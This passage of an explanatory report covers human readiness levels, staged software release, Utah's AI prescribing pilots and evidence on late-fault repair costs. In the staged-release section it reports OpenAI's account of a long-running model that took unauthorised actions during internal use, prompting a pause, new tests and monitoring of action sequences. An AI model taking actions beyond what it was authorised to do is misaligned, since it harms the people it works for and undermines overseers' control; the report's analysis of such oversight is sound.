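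This means the FAA could adopt the scale without inventing many new forms, but it doesn't show that FAA programmes fill in the existing ones well. In early 2026 the agency was still researching how the scale fits its processes, and NASA had started to consider using it, according to See's remarks at an industry forum, reported by Censer, the editor of *Aerospace America*.

The US defence department has gone further. In 2022 one of its committees was working out how to adopt the standard, according to Johns Hopkins University's applied physics laboratory (Johns Hopkins APL, 2022). A Senate committee's bill then included a section on "incorporating human readiness levels" into research and testing (U.S. Congress). Accounts of the act that followed differ. Georgia Tech's research institute (GTRI, 2025) says the act mandates HRLs in all established defence programmes. HFES's *2025 NDAA Directs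 DOD to Report HRL Levels for All Major Programs* (2025) gives a narrower account, in which the department must consider whether to incorporate the standard and must report the HRL of every major programme. HFES's account is more believable because the society had campaigned for the measure for years and had reason to describe it in the strongest terms.

The department formally adopted the standard on 1 August 2025. *DoD Adopts Standard for Human Readiness Levels* (2025), the announcement from the Office of the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering, says that programmes can apply the scale within their existing processes, but it does not name any programmes that must use it. See expects the pressure to use the scale to come through contracts, as the department starts writing human readiness levels into them.

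The standard has changed little. After an audit by ANSI, HFES (2023) proposed limited revisions, which specify that teams may test with students, colleagues and retired operators up to HRL 4 but must test with representative users from HRL 5. HFES still listed the 2021 edition in spring 2026 and says the standard is due for review that year.

### Objections and replies

The standard specifies what experts should find out but not how. HFES left out methods on purpose, because other standards already cover them and the right ones vary from project to project. This works for an organisation with a good human factors department. But Johnsen and Aminoff think the scale is most useful to teams with little expertise, and those teams are the least able to choose methods for themselves.

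Handley and colleagues pair the human readiness level (HRL) scale with the Human Views, eight sets of models that describe the people in a system, including their tasks, roles, training and limitations. Systems engineers use similar models for the technical parts. To answer an HRL question about whether the team has described each user's tasks, the expert can look in the views for tasks and roles. Of the 39 questions in the first four levels, 35 have a matching view.

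One of the four that do not is whether the team has identified the main human performance problems and risks, arguably the most important question at HRL 1. The views also stop applying after HRL 4. They only store evidence, so somebody still has to do the interviews and run the tests. The published standard has an appendix on "process considerations" that the early draft lacks, which suggests that its writers saw the need too.

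#### Does a higher level mean a better system?

The same paper contains the fullest account of the scale in use. The US Army wanted a vehicle version of the handheld software that soldiers on foot use to request artillery fire. At HRL 1, the team studied the entrance tests and training of the soldiers who would use the new version and learned that they also operate laser range finders. The designers then looked for ways to connect the range finders automatically. Handley and colleagues believe that without the scale the designers would have thought of this later or not at all.

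The new version had reached HRL 5 when they wrote, although its most recent usability test had found 13 issues that missed the Army's target, including trouble saving frequently used messages as favourites. This is acceptable, because testing at HRL 5 is meant to find problems while designers can still fix them. But the rating mostly records that the team has done certain work, so a manager who sees only the "5" cannot tell whether the test found 13 issues or none.

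HFES would reply that results count for more at higher levels. At HRL 7 experts must check whether the system meets its main performance measures, and by HRL 8 the project should have resolved any remaining problems. The choice of measure therefore matters, and the Army's was inconsistent. Handley and colleagues describe the target as 85 per cent of soldiers completing a task at the first attempt. They then count the 13 failures by a different test, under which a task fails if fewer than 85 per cent of soldiers rate its ease of use as 3 or 4 out of 4. People can find a task easy and still get it wrong. Austrian and colleagues mention an alternative, the Human Readiness Assessment, which measures situation awareness, usability and workload directly.

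#### What a single number hides

A shore control room might have excellent alarms but an untested procedure for taking over a drifting ship. Because a system reaches a level only if every answer is yes, the untested procedure keeps the whole rating low. This is appropriate for safety, but a manager can't tell from the rating alone which part is weak. The rating also depends on which questions the experts include. The Army team left out maintenance at HRL 4 to 8 because the platform that hosts the software handles its updates. This seems reasonable, but a team under pressure could drop an awkward question in the same way.

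O'Neil's scheme for the Coast Guard avoids the problem by keeping a separate rating for each domain. For software built in small pieces, HFES's solution is to report how much of the system is at each level. In its example, 30 per cent of the system is at HRL 6, 20 per cent at HRL 5, 10 per cent at HRL 4, 25 per cent at HRL 3 and 15 per cent at HRL 2.

These figures should not be averaged, because the levels are ranks and the step from 1 to 2 is not necessarily equal to the step from 5 to 6. The average, 4.25, would also give the impression that the system has been through its first tests with mock-ups, although 40 per cent of it has not. Under the strict rule, the system is at HRL 2. Subtracting an HRL from a TRL has a similar weakness, since a gap of two levels may represent a month's work or two years'. The result is rough, although HFES allows for this a little by treating gaps as more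 serious from TRL 6.

#### Who marks the work?

The experts who make the rating usually belong to the project. Handley and colleagues say that using the scale successfully requires qualified experts on the design and development team. They know the system best, but they also have an interest in the result. A low rating may delay the project that pays their salaries, but it may also bring in more money for human factors, so their interest could bias the rating up or down.

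As safeguards, the experts must justify the rating in writing, and from HRL 5 their tests must use people from outside the design team. Neither safeguard provides an outside rater. In the Army project, the team calculated a new HRL whenever the TRL rose, and the two matched every time. Handley and colleagues take this as a sign that human factors work can keep pace with engineering. They may be right, but the people who did the work also helped rate it, and lenient ratings would have produced the same matches.

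#### Moving back down

Human readiness may stall or fall, as Austrian and colleagues assume in their study, although a readiness level can suggest that progress only goes one way. The Army's software for soldiers on foot had reached HRL 9, but the vehicle version went back to HRL 1 because it had different equipment, users and tasks. The team could reuse some earlier work, so the vehicle version moved up the levels faster. HFES gives a similar example of a mature robot that engineers adapt to crawl over aircraft and look for metal fatigue. The robot has a high TRL, but nobody has assessed how an inspector would find cracks through its camera, so the project must work through every HRL again.

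These cases are easy because the change is large and obvious. It is harder to decide how a new alarm threshold or a redesigned menu should affect the rating. HFES asks experts to evaluate planned upgrades to a system in service, but leaves them to judge whether the rating should drop and how far. For software that changes every few weeks, and for AI systems in particular, a project could easily end up quoting a rating for a version nobody uses any more.

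#### Narrower tools

Charalambous, Fletcher and Webb of Cranfield University developed a separate Human Factors Readiness Level tool for factories where people work alongside robots. Because it covers only one kind of workplace, its questions can be specific, such as whether workers trust the robot. HFES's questions have to fit missiles, ferries and a leadership course for new officers, so experts must adapt them each time. However, the Cranfield tool's results mean little outside the factory, whereas a defence department wants to compare very different programmes. Austrian and colleagues describe another scale called Human Factors Readiness Levels, which has little in common with the Cranfield tool apart from the name. Hale and others proposed it in 2011, and it later went into a software tool for purchasing decisions.

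### Do raters agree, and do ratings help?

The working group that finished the scale tried to find out whether two qualified experts would give the same project the same HRL. In *Understanding Human Readiness Levels*, Salazar, See and colleagues describe a small test in which members of the group each read an account of a past project with a known human factors problem. Each member picked the first question on the scale that would have caught the problem. The researchers then compared these answers with an expert's, using an index from 0 for no agreement to 1 for perfect agreement.

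The paper describes the index but does not report its value. About 15 members also tried the scale on other past cases and completed a standard ten-question usability survey, but the paper does not report the survey score either. Even good results would not have shown how well the scale works on unfinished projects, because matching a known problem to a question is much easier than deciding whether a half-finished project has done enough to justify a yes. The participants were also members of the group developing the scale. No published figure was found for how closely independent raters agree on the level of a system still in development.

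To assess the scale's validity, Salazar and colleagues compared it with existing standards, including the British JSP 912, and found that it covers many of the same topics. Both require a project to appoint people with human factors expertise, for example, and to describe users' roles. The comparison is a useful check for obvious omissions, but it cannot show that projects with higher ratings produce better systems.

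Most of the remaining evidence is retrospective. The working group took past failures its members knew first-hand and asked how early the scale would have detected them. It judged that one would have been detected at HRL 1. But anyone who knows what went wrong can find a question that would have revealed it. The exercise also includes no projects that went well, so it cannot show how often the scale raises false alarms.

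Austrian and colleagues reviewed the literature from 2010 to 2022 and found only retrospective cases. They report 14, but their table lists 12, including the Stinger. At least four of the 12 appear to be worked examples from the standard. They found no organisation that had built the scale into a large purchasing process and used it from the start. The scale has since been used during the development of the Army software, but there was no similar project without ratings for comparison. One of the paper's authors also led the human factors work for the Army office in charge of the software.

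The closest comparison is the TRL, which has a longer record. Handley and colleagues cite a 1999 GAO report as evidence that programmes using mature technologies control cost and delay better, and argue that equal attention to people should bring similar benefits. The analogy is reasonable but goes beyond the evidence in two ways. First, the finding concerns mature technology, and rating technology is only one way to help bring it to maturity. Second, programmes that wait for mature technology may also be better managed or less ambitious in other respects, which would lower their costs anyway.

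There is no known controlled test of the HRL. A basic one would not be expensive. Two teams of experts could separately rate the same dozen projects from the same documents, which would at least show whether an HRL of 4 means the same thing to both. They could then follow the projects into service to see whether those with large gaps at TRL 6 needed more redesign than the rest. The American defence department will soon have the raw data for this second step if it reports the HRL of its major programmes, as Congress apparently requires.

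## The case for releasing early and learning from use

Before putting a system into service, a project that follows the readiness scale has to show that people can use it. Advocates of early release think much of this proof can only come from real use.

### Asking people about work that does not exist

Suppose the imaginary shipping company asks experienced captains what they would need in a shore control room. They ask for the sound of the engine, because they rely on it at sea. The company writes this into the requirements, freezes them and fits microphones to 40 ships. Operators then turn the sound off, because four engines at once are just noise. The captains didn't mention the hard part of the operators' job, which is deciding which ship to look at, because they had never had to do it.

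The envisioned world problem, as Miller and Feigh define it in *Addressing the envisioned world problem*, is that of building technology for a field of work that does not exist yet. Woods and Dekker, who had studied plans for future air traffic control, introduced the term in *Anticipating the effects of technological change* (2000). They saw four difficulties. People hold several different pictures of the future at once, and each picture is vague about the daily work. The pictures may also contradict what researchers already know about how people respond to new technology. Advocates of a new system are too confident that it will have the effects they predict and no others.

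A new tool also changes the work it was meant for. An operator with a dependable drift alarm will gradually stop checking for drift, which makes a task analysis that assumed regular checks out of date. Bainbridge's ironies describe the same process on a larger scale. *Approaching Unanticipated Consequences* (2023) repeats an earlier finding that software designers lack reliable methods for anticipating the undesirable effects of an innovation.

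This is a good argument against fixing detailed requirements early, but a weaker one against early analysis. Miller and Feigh think specialists can trace a path from existing work to future work, and they tried this on a decision aid for human spaceflight. Simulators help too. Cummings and Mitchell used simulated drones and saw how scheduling advice could distract an operator. Simulators leave out mainly the effects of time and circumstance, such as months of boredom, customers who do something odd, and the shortcuts colleagues teach one another.

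### When analysis costs more than a fix

Suppose a study costs £4,000 and has an even chance of finding a certain fault before release. It is worth paying for only if the fault would otherwise cost more than £8,000, counting both the repair and any harm. A confusing menu that a developer can rearrange in an afternoon would cost far less than that, but a sensor missing from 40 ships would easily cost more.

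Software developers meet far more faults of the first kind, and many have organised their work accordingly. Agile developers work in short cycles, often of a few weeks, and show users a working version at the end of each. Lean developers release the smallest product that will test whether anybody wants it. Both groups want to discover their mistakes within weeks rather than years. Some evidence supports their approach, since a study of 171 software projects found no consistent increase in the effort needed to fix faults later.

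Some AI companies call their version of this view iterative deployment. In an earlier statement, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, OpenAI explained that it used to expect artificial general intelligence to arrive as a single sudden change. It now expects a series of increasingly useful systems, and concludes that the way to make the next one safe is "to learn from the current system". This conclusion depends on progress being gradual, because experience with the current system may not carry over to one that differs sharply from it.

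### How a staged release works

In a staged release, the developer gives the system to a small group, monitors what happens, corrects the faults that appear, and then gives it to more people. The cycle repeats with each larger group.

OpenAI described one such cycle in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), about a model that works on its own for long periods. It first let a limited group inside the company use the model. The model failed in ways that OpenAI's pre-release tests had not captured, including taking unauthorised actions, so OpenAI paused access. Its engineers turned the failures into new tests and trained the model to do better on them. They also began to monitor whole sequences of actions and gave users more control. OpenAI then restored access, still to a limited group. It reports that doing better on the new tests led to safer behaviour in real use.

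OpenAI concluded that no fixed set of tests can foresee every behaviour, so a developer also needs to monitor a system closely and be able to pause or withdraw it. The episode supports this, although the account comes from OpenAI, whose methods it vindicates. The size of the first release also matters a great deal, because OpenAI would have learned the same thing from the same failures among millions of customers, but with much more harm.

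### The conditions it needs

Developers usually learn about a fault only after someone runs into it, so early release is suitable only when any harm can be reversed. The shipping company can try a new alarm layout while a crew is still on board to take over, a protection that Massterly's three-vessel trial also relied on. The company cannot use a trial to find out whether an uncrewed ship's anchor will hold in a narrow channel.

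Failures must also be visible. A frozen screen is obvious, but wrong advice that looks reasonable can go unnoticed for months, especially if the user has no other source to check it against. This is a particular problem in highly automated systems, which can mask a growing fault.

Changes also have to be cheap and quick. If a company discovers a fault in the second week but can't repair it until the third year, the discovery helps users very little in the meantime. Even in software, a repair may require new training or a new safety approval, which can take much longer than the programming.

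Finally, users need to be able to refuse the system or report problems with it. Customers can delete an app they dislike, but control-room operators can't remove a system they work with, and may hesitate to complain to the manager who bought it. Other people affected by the system may have no say at all, such as a fishing crew who meet an uncrewed ship during a trial they never agreed to join.

### An AI that prescribes acne treatments

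Utah has set up a staged release that meets these conditions better than most. In October 2026, the state allowed an AI from Nolla Health to write initial prescriptions for acne under physician oversight, according to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026). Patients answer a questionnaire and scan their faces with a phone. They get a treatment plan in 10 to 15 minutes and, if appropriate, a prescription, according to *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (ABC News, 2026).

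The AI can choose only from approved creams and other topical treatments. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* lists the patients it must turn away or refer to a person, including anyone under 18, pregnant or with severe acne. The office sets out three stages of supervision, and the company gives the patient numbers:

- In the first stage, covering 100 patients, two physicians independently approve every prescription before it goes to a pharmacy.
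- In the second, covering up to 500 patients, the AI issues prescriptions directly and a physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly.
- In the third, a physician checks a monthly sample of at least 10 per cent, along with every case that involves a side effect.

Published accounts differ on the details. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), for example, describes daily reviews in the second stage and a weekly sample in the third.

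The company can move up a stage only if it reaches 95 per cent agreement with physicians, has no serious adverse events and obtains the state's written approval. A serious adverse event at any point sends every prescription back to human review. Patients can reach a physician at any hour without paying extra.

#### What the first 500 patients can reveal

Suppose the AI mistakes an uncommon rash for acne, and 1 patient in 200 has that rash. If patients are independent of one another, the chance that none of the first 100 has it is (199/200)^100, or about 0.61. The fault therefore has a 39 per cent chance of appearing in the first stage, and a 92 per cent chance of appearing among the first 500 patients.

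| Patients affected by the fault | Chance it appears in the first 100 | Chance it appears in the first 500 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 99% | Over 99.9% |
| 1 in 200 | 39% | 92% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 39% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 5% |

Zaid Fadul, Nolla's chief medical adviser, told KSL for *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* that the first hundred patients are "really critically important". This stage protects patients best because physicians act before the prescription goes out. A hundred patients are enough to reveal common faults, but more likely than not they will fail to reveal a fault that affects 1 in 200. Fadul said the second stage would cover the next 500 or so patients, which would bring the total to about 600 and raise the chance of finding such a fault to 95 per cent.

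The safety targets have the same limitation. After 100 patients with no serious adverse event, the true rate could still be as high as 3 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. After 500 such patients, the limit falls to about 0.6 per cent. The agreement target is even looser. A single patient with the rash would lower agreement from 100 to 99 per cent, still well above the required 95, so the fault would be found only if somebody investigated that one disagreement.

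Early patients may also differ from later ones. Suppose patients with the rash make up 1 in 200 of the eventual users but only 1 in 1,000 of those who sign up first. The chance of seeing the fault among the first 500 drops from 92 per cent to 39 per cent.

The physician also has to notice the fault when it appears. If reviewers recognise the rash only half the time, the chance of catching the fault in 500 patients is 71 per cent. Reviewing hundreds of recommendations that are nearly always right is also the kind of monitoring that Bainbridge thought people do badly. The company must report agreement rates, referrals and complaints to the state, but a high agreement rate may mean that the AI is good or that the reviewers have stopped checking carefully. The state could find out which by planting a few wrong recommendations and counting how many the reviewers catch.

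In the third stage, if the company has 1,000 new patients a month, a 10 per cent sample contains 100 of them. Each month's sample then has a 39 per cent chance of including the fault, rising to 92 per cent over five months. By then the fault will have reached about 25 patients. If they have used the wrong cream for a few weeks, that is tolerable, and reports of side effects would probably expose the problem sooner. The same delay would not be tolerable for a heart drug. By its own rule, the state is less willing to run a test the greater the harm and the harder it is to undo.

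The early release in Utah also followed a good deal of analysis. Fadul says the company had tested more than 10,000 cases beforehand, and ASCO AI in Oncology reports the company's claim that clinicians agreed with over 96 per cent of the AI's recommendations in real cases. A fault affecting 1 in 200 cases would almost certainly have appeared in testing on that scale, provided that the cases resembled the patients now signing up and somebody checked them closely.

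#### Correcting the supervision as well

Utah has already revised an earlier pilot, in which an AI from the company Doctronic renews existing prescriptions. The original terms allowed the whole pilot to advance after 250 prescriptions, but the state now requires 250 for each group of medications. If the original 250 had been split evenly among ten groups, each group could have advanced after 25 prescriptions, which would have given a 12 per cent chance of revealing a fault that affects 1 in 200 of that group's prescriptions. With 250 per group, the chance is 71 per cent. The state also removed two drugs from the list.

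The early results show that measured success depends heavily on who is checking. ICT&Health's *AI autonomously prescribes drugs. Is it safe?* reports that physicians agreed with 91 per cent of the AI's renewals, and that this rose to 97 per cent after a second physician's review. If the target were 95 per cent, the AI would fail on the first figure and pass on the second. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, nobody had reported a serious safety incident after about three months. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits, and had scheduled most of those measurements for later phases.

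Utah's Medical Board has raised concerns about oversight of the prescribing pilots, and Sara Gerke, a law professor, questions whether Nolla's system needs approval from the federal drug regulator, a requirement that a state cannot waive. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's acne contract, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), lasts 12 months and forbids the company to disclaim liability for harm. That liability gives the company a reason to look for faults, but patients must discover they were harmed before they can sue.

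### The incremental commitment model

The National Research Council's committee proposed a middle position in 2007. Under its incremental commitment model, a project runs in repeated cycles. In each cycle, the team works on the users' needs, the design and the evaluation together, in only as much detail as the next decision requires. The people responsible then review the remaining risks and decide whether to commit more money, do more work first, change the plan or stop.

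The shipping company might spend its first cycle on the fan-out estimate and paper scenarios. If four ships per operator looks feasible, it pays for a simulator. If operators cope in the simulator, it equips one ship, keeping the crew aboard, and later equips a second. The company moves to real use when only real use can answer the remaining questions and the crew can contain the consequences if something goes wrong. By then, it has ruled out the mistakes it could find on paper.

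Human risks count in each decision alongside cost and schedule. These risks, according to the National Research Council, include poorly understood work, too little contact with the people affected, and specifying the user interface too early. The last of these gives considerable support to the case for early release. A manager may still accept a known risk, such as an imperfect off-the-shelf interface, in order to use a technology at all.

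With this model, a team needs less foresight than it would for a complete early analysis, but it still has to recognise a risk before it can plan a cycle around it. The committee proposed addressing the envisioned world problem by continuing to study how people work, at a lower level of effort, through deployment.

The model's weak point is the judgement of risk at the end of each cycle. A manager who fears delay and expense can rate the human risk as low and skip the human factors work while still following the model. The committee found no established method for estimating how much of this work a project needs, so specialists who argue for a larger share of the next cycle have little evidence to weigh against the manager's figures for cost and delay.

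## Does a fault cost more to fix the later it is found?

Specialists who want a larger share of the budget usually argue that a fault costs more to fix the later it is found. The cost escalation ratio is the cost of fixing a fault at a late stage divided by the cost of fixing it at the stage where it arose. If the imaginary shipping company could correct a misleading alarm in 2 hours on a mock-up but would need 20 hours once the control room is open, the ratio is 10.

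Published ratios of late to early repair costs range from about 1, which means no increase, to more than 1,500. Much of the spread comes from differences in what people were building and what researchers counted as a cost.

### Why the cost might rise

A project team makes a few large decisions first and then bases many smaller ones on them. McConnell (2001) points out in *An Ounce of Prevention* that changing one sentence in a requirements document can mean changing hundreds of lines of code, dozens of test cases and many pages of the user manual. In McConnell's example, developers in a hurry to ship a program build its printing feature on top of the code for the screen display. Three months later, users want better printing, but by then the printing and display code are so entangled that separating them is slow and likely to introduce new errors.

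Critics such as Kent Beck, an early advocate of agile methods, thought that late changes to software no longer had to be so expensive. McConnell replied that code and tests depend on requirements however a team organises its work. But if the team delivers the software in small pieces, users find a mistake before the developers have built much on top of it. Someone who accepts McConnell's reasoning can therefore still favour early release, because it can keep the ratio low.

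### From four companies' data to a general rule

Barry Boehm, an American software engineer, first reported in 1976 that software faults cost more to fix the later they are found. In his 1981 textbook *Software Engineering Economics*, he plotted how this cost rose, using data from large projects at IBM, GTE, Bell Labs and the aerospace company TRW. On the larger projects, the cost of a fix rose about a hundredfold before the software was delivered. His data from small projects gave a flatter curve.

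In *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?*, Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2016) looked for the evidence behind this curve and found that the individual data points from the original studies had not been published. For two of the companies, it is unclear whether "cost" means hours of work or money. Nearly every later citation that Menzies and colleagues found led back to Boehm's book or related papers.

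The rule became more definite as people repeated it. McConnell quotes a 1988 paper by Boehm and Papaccio, which put the ratio between 50 and 200 for requirements faults that reach the field. According to *Mitigating Risks in Software Development through Effective Requirements Engineering* (2023), Boehm and Basili gave a figure in 2001 of about 100 for faults found after delivery, but only about 5 for small, non-critical systems. A manager who applied the figure of 100 to a small, non-critical project could overestimate the ratio by a factor of twenty.

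Some large ratios come from combining smaller ones. A white paper from IBM sets the cost of fixing a fault at 1 during coding, 0.1 to 0.2 during requirements, and 20 during maintenance. Dividing 20 by 0.1 gives the paper's headline ratio of 200 to 1, and dividing it by 0.2 gives 100 to 1. Both results assume that the smaller ratios apply to the same kind of fault.

Other reports differ on whether the increase is steep, and readers can rarely check them. McConnell cites a 1998 report from Hughes Aircraft as showing that an average requirements fault takes 10 times as much effort to correct in system testing as during requirements analysis. Menzies and colleagues took tables in the same report, covering more than 66,000 faults, as evidence that the cost need not rise exponentially, or even at every stage. At a workshop, participants from Toshiba and IBM reported ratios of 137 and 117 for large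 projects but gave no raw data. NASA's Johnson Space Center found that certain non-critical faults took 1.2 hours to fix early in a project and 1.5 hours late, a ratio of 1.25.

Practitioners believe the rule anyway. Menzies and colleagues asked software engineers to rate 11 common claims about their field, and the claim that requirements faults cost most to fix in production and least early on ranked highest. Its median score was 5 out of 5, but only 16 people rated it, so this is a rough indication of opinion.

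### Spacecraft, aircraft and drones

The hardware ratios that many systems engineers quote come from NASA. *Error Cost Escalation Through the Project Life Cycle* (Stecklein, Dabney and colleagues, 2004) sets the cost of fixing a requirements fault at 1 unit if the team finds it during the requirements phase. The same fault costs 3 to 8 units to fix if found during design, 7 to 16 during build, 21 to 78 during integration and testing, and from 29 to more than 1,500 in operation.

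These ranges are the results of three different calculations, not the spread between easy faults and hard ones. iSYSTEM's *How much do embedded systems development errors actually cost?*, a blog post from a company that sells development tools, describes the calculations and reproduces their results.

| Stage at which the team finds the fault | Spacecraft, from the cost of each phase | Aircraft, from hardware faults | Satellite, from a computer model |
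|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Design | 8 | 3 to 4 | 4 |
| Build | 16 | 13 to 16 | 7 |
| Test | 21 | 61 to 78 | 28 |
| Operation | 29 | 157 to 186 | 1,615 |

For the spacecraft, Stecklein and colleagues used the cost of each phase of a finished project to calculate what a correction would cost at each stage. The ratios rise fairly steadily. For the aircraft, they studied which hardware faults occurred during a twenty-year development project, when they occurred, and what they cost to fix. This is the closest of the three to a record of actual repairs, and its ratios rise much faster.

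The figure of 1,615 comes from the hypothetical satellite. Stecklein and colleagues fed cost estimates into a computer model to calculate the cost of correcting various faults at different stages. Engineers cannot normally visit a communications satellite in orbit to repair it, so fixing a fault in operation is extremely expensive. A control room on shore is much easier to reach. Up to the test stage, when engineers still have access to the hardware, the satellite's ratio is only 28.

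People who quote the paper often leave out these distinctions. *How Systems Engineering Can Save your Business Money* (2025), a leaflet from Britain's Institute for Systems Engineering (IfSE), gives the range in operation as 29 to 1,615 with a "mean" of 250, and tells managers that a $1 fix at the requirements stage will cost $250 in operation. It does not explain how the mean was calculated. A simple average of the three results is about 600, and a geometric mean, which gives less weight to the largest, is about 200. Neither would be a good forecast for an ordinary project, because the three results describe very different systems and one of them is a model.

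NASA's paper also contains a table of nine earlier estimates. Menzies and colleagues checked them and found that only Boehm's 1981 book contained real project data. Four were fictitious examples, one was a pen-and-paper exercise, and another gave a ratio of 1,000 with no source. The apparent agreement among the nine therefore adds little support beyond Boehm's data, though this does not invalidate NASA's own three calculations.

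#### Two drone programmes

Tan, Otto and Wood (2017), in *Relative impact of early versus late design decisions in systems development*, studied actual faults in two drone programmes at a large aerospace company over seven years. The programmes had 211 system-level requirements, and the researchers found 58 cases in which the design missed one. They used change requests, failure reports, design reports and the minutes of design reviews to trace each miss to the decision that caused it. Two engineers on the projects repeated the tracing, and their answers agreed well.

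Of the 58 faults, 32 originated before concept freeze, 25 between concept freeze and design freeze, and one after design freeze. A typical early fault was a pair of requirements that could not both be met, such as a payload too heavy for the range the drone was supposed to fly. The company found most faults much later than it made them:

| Stage | Faults that originated there | Faults found there |
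|---|---|---|
| Before concept freeze | 32 | 8 |
| Between concept freeze and design freeze | 25 | 7 |
| Testing, after design freeze | 1 | 19 |
| In service | 0 | 24 |

Thirteen of the faults found in testing were discovered only in the final flight tests. The company's design reviews had not revealed them, which gives some support to advocates of early release. However, better analysis or a cheap prototype might also have revealed them.

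To calculate the ratio, Tan and colleagues compared the number of activities the company had to redo with the number it would have redone had it found the fault immediately. *A Comparison of Design Decisions Made Early and Late in Development* (Tan, Otto and Wood, 2017), their conference paper on the same programmes, gives the results by stage. For faults that originated before concept freeze, the ratio was 2.9 if the company found them before design freeze, 15.1 if in testing and 12.0 if in service. The average was 13.0.

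An activity is an entry in the project schedule, such as a heat analysis or a flight test. Counting activities treats a short calculation and a week of flying as equal, so 13 is not a ratio of money spent. The method also guarantees some increase, because engineers who find a fault where it arose redo one activity, but if they find it later, the count includes the activities along the chain from its origin to its discovery. This is reasonable, since later work often depends on the faulty decision, but it means that 13 is partly a measure of how many steps the company's schedule contained.

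When a concept-stage fault surfaced in service, the company usually changed the requirement, accepted that the drone did not meet the original one, and adjusted how people operated it. The rework was then mainly paperwork, so the fall from 15.1 in testing to 12.0 in service does not mean that faults became easier to repair. The conference paper reports that the company never fixed nine of 58 faults because of the expense. Thirteen of the other 49 required recertifying the drone as well as changing the drawings.

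The two papers are also inconsistent about what the figure of 13 means. In places, Tan and colleagues describe it as the cost of changing an early decision relative to a later one, but the conference paper's abstract gives that difference as fivefold. Their tables show that the ratio was 13.0 for faults that arose before concept freeze, 7.4 for those that arose between the two freezes and 2.9 for those that arose after design freeze. So 13 is best read as how many times more a concept-stage fault costs to fix if it is found late. All of this evidence comes from one company, and Tan and colleagues warn that the pattern may not hold for very large systems or small projects.

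### 171 software projects

Menzies and colleagues tested the rule on software and found almost no sign of it. They studied 171 commercial projects from 2006 to 2014, mostly in the United States and Mexico, for products such as banking systems, consumer applications and medical devices. All the teams used the Team Software Process, a method in which developers log their work to the minute, check it against personal checklists and have colleagues inspect it. The method was developed at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, where two of the researchers worked.

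The researchers calculated the time to fix a fault by taking all the time that people spent on a review, inspection or test and dividing it by the number of faults it dealt with. For example, if three people spend 30 minutes each in a review and deal with six faults, each fault counts as 15 minutes. This includes the time to find the fault, prepare a fix and check it, but leaves out interruptions. The median times for requirements faults were as follows:

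| Where the team removed the fault | Median minutes per fault | Ratio to requirements review |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements review | 13 | 1.0 |
| Requirements inspection | 12 | 0.9 |
| Design review | 10 | 0.8 |
| Design inspection | 9 | 0.7 |
| Code inspection | 13 | 1.0 |
| Unit test | 10 | 0.8 |
| Integration test | 33 | 2.5 |
| System test | 24 | 1.8 |

A rise from 13 minutes to 33 is far less than a hundredfold increase. Menzies and colleagues also looked at the faults that took longest to fix, since medians would not reveal a few extreme cases. At the 90th percentile, the time tripled, from 42 minutes at requirements review to 126 at system test. The only statistically significant increase in the whole data set, also threefold, was for faults that arose during planning and remained until unit test.

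This is strong evidence against a universal law, but it does not prove that the ratio for requirements faults is 1. The times varied widely. At system test, the middle half of the times for requirements faults spanned 108 minutes, although the median was 24. Menzies and colleagues also counted a difference only if it passed a test at 99 per cent confidence and was more than a small effect. A real ratio of 2 or 3 could easily fail to meet these criteria.

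The study's way of measuring time could distort the ratio in either direction. Dividing a session's time equally among its faults makes a fault that took two hours look the same as a typing error dealt with in the same session. A long test that finds only one or two faults makes each appear to take a long time, which should exaggerate the times for late faults, yet these were still notably low.

The projects studied limit how far the result applies. The median project lasted 61 days, had a team of six and added or changed about 4,200 lines of code, so there was little time to build much on a mistake. The teams were also unusually disciplined, and removed 44 per cent of their faults before coding. Menzies and colleagues doubt that the teams' method alone could eliminate such a supposedly widespread problem. But if careful reviews catch the worst requirements faults early, those that survive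 until system test may be easier to fix.

Finally, the data stop before delivery. Menzies and colleagues argue that this should not matter much, because earlier papers also reported large increases before delivery. This is a good reply to Boehm's curve, but it has little bearing on costs that begin only with delivery, such as retraining users or visiting every site where the product is installed.

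### What makes the ratio high or low

The findings are compatible if the ratio depends on what a team must redo besides the faulty part. As an invented example, the shipping company might have two faults: an alarm with misleading wording, and a missing sensor that operators need to tell which way a ship is drifting.

A designer can reword the alarm on a mock-up in 2 hours. Once the system is in service, the rewording still takes 2 hours, but the company also needs 20 hours to retest the alarm software and half an hour to brief each of its 60 operators. An engineer needs 10 hours to add the sensor to the drawings. After that, each ship takes 25 hours to refit, and getting the change approved takes 100 hours.

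| Fault and what the company counts | Hours | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm wording, on a mock-up | 2 | 1 |
| In service: rewording only | 2 | 1 |
| In service: rewording and retesting | 22 | 11 |
| In service: rewording, retesting and briefing operators | 52 | 26 |
| Missing sensor, on the drawings | 10 | 1 |
| After the first ship is built | 135 | 13.5 |
| After all 40 ships are built | 1,110 | 111 |

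The alarm's ratio can be 1, 11 or 26 for the same fault, depending on whose time the company counts. Modular software lowers the ratio because it is built in separate parts, so developers can change one without disturbing the others. If the alarm messages are in a file that nothing else depends on, retesting might take 1 hour instead of 20, and the ratio without the briefing would be 1.5.

For the sensor, the number of ships matters most. Equipping one ship first and keeping its crew aboard, as in the incremental commitment model, would let the company find the fault at a cost ratio of 13.5 instead of 111. Tan and colleagues cite an extreme example from the photocopier maker Ricoh, where a design fault reportedly cost $35 to fix during design and $690,000 in field service, a ratio of nearly 20,000. They do not explain how Ricoh arrived at these figures, but a company that sends technicians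 to thousands of offices could plausibly spend that much.

Recertification and contract changes also raise the ratio because they can be expensive even when the repair is small. *Mitigating Risks in Software Development through Effective Requirements Engineering* suggests the increase is largest when a fault has become part of the architecture, the contracts or the data in use, but presents this as a judgement rather than a measurement.

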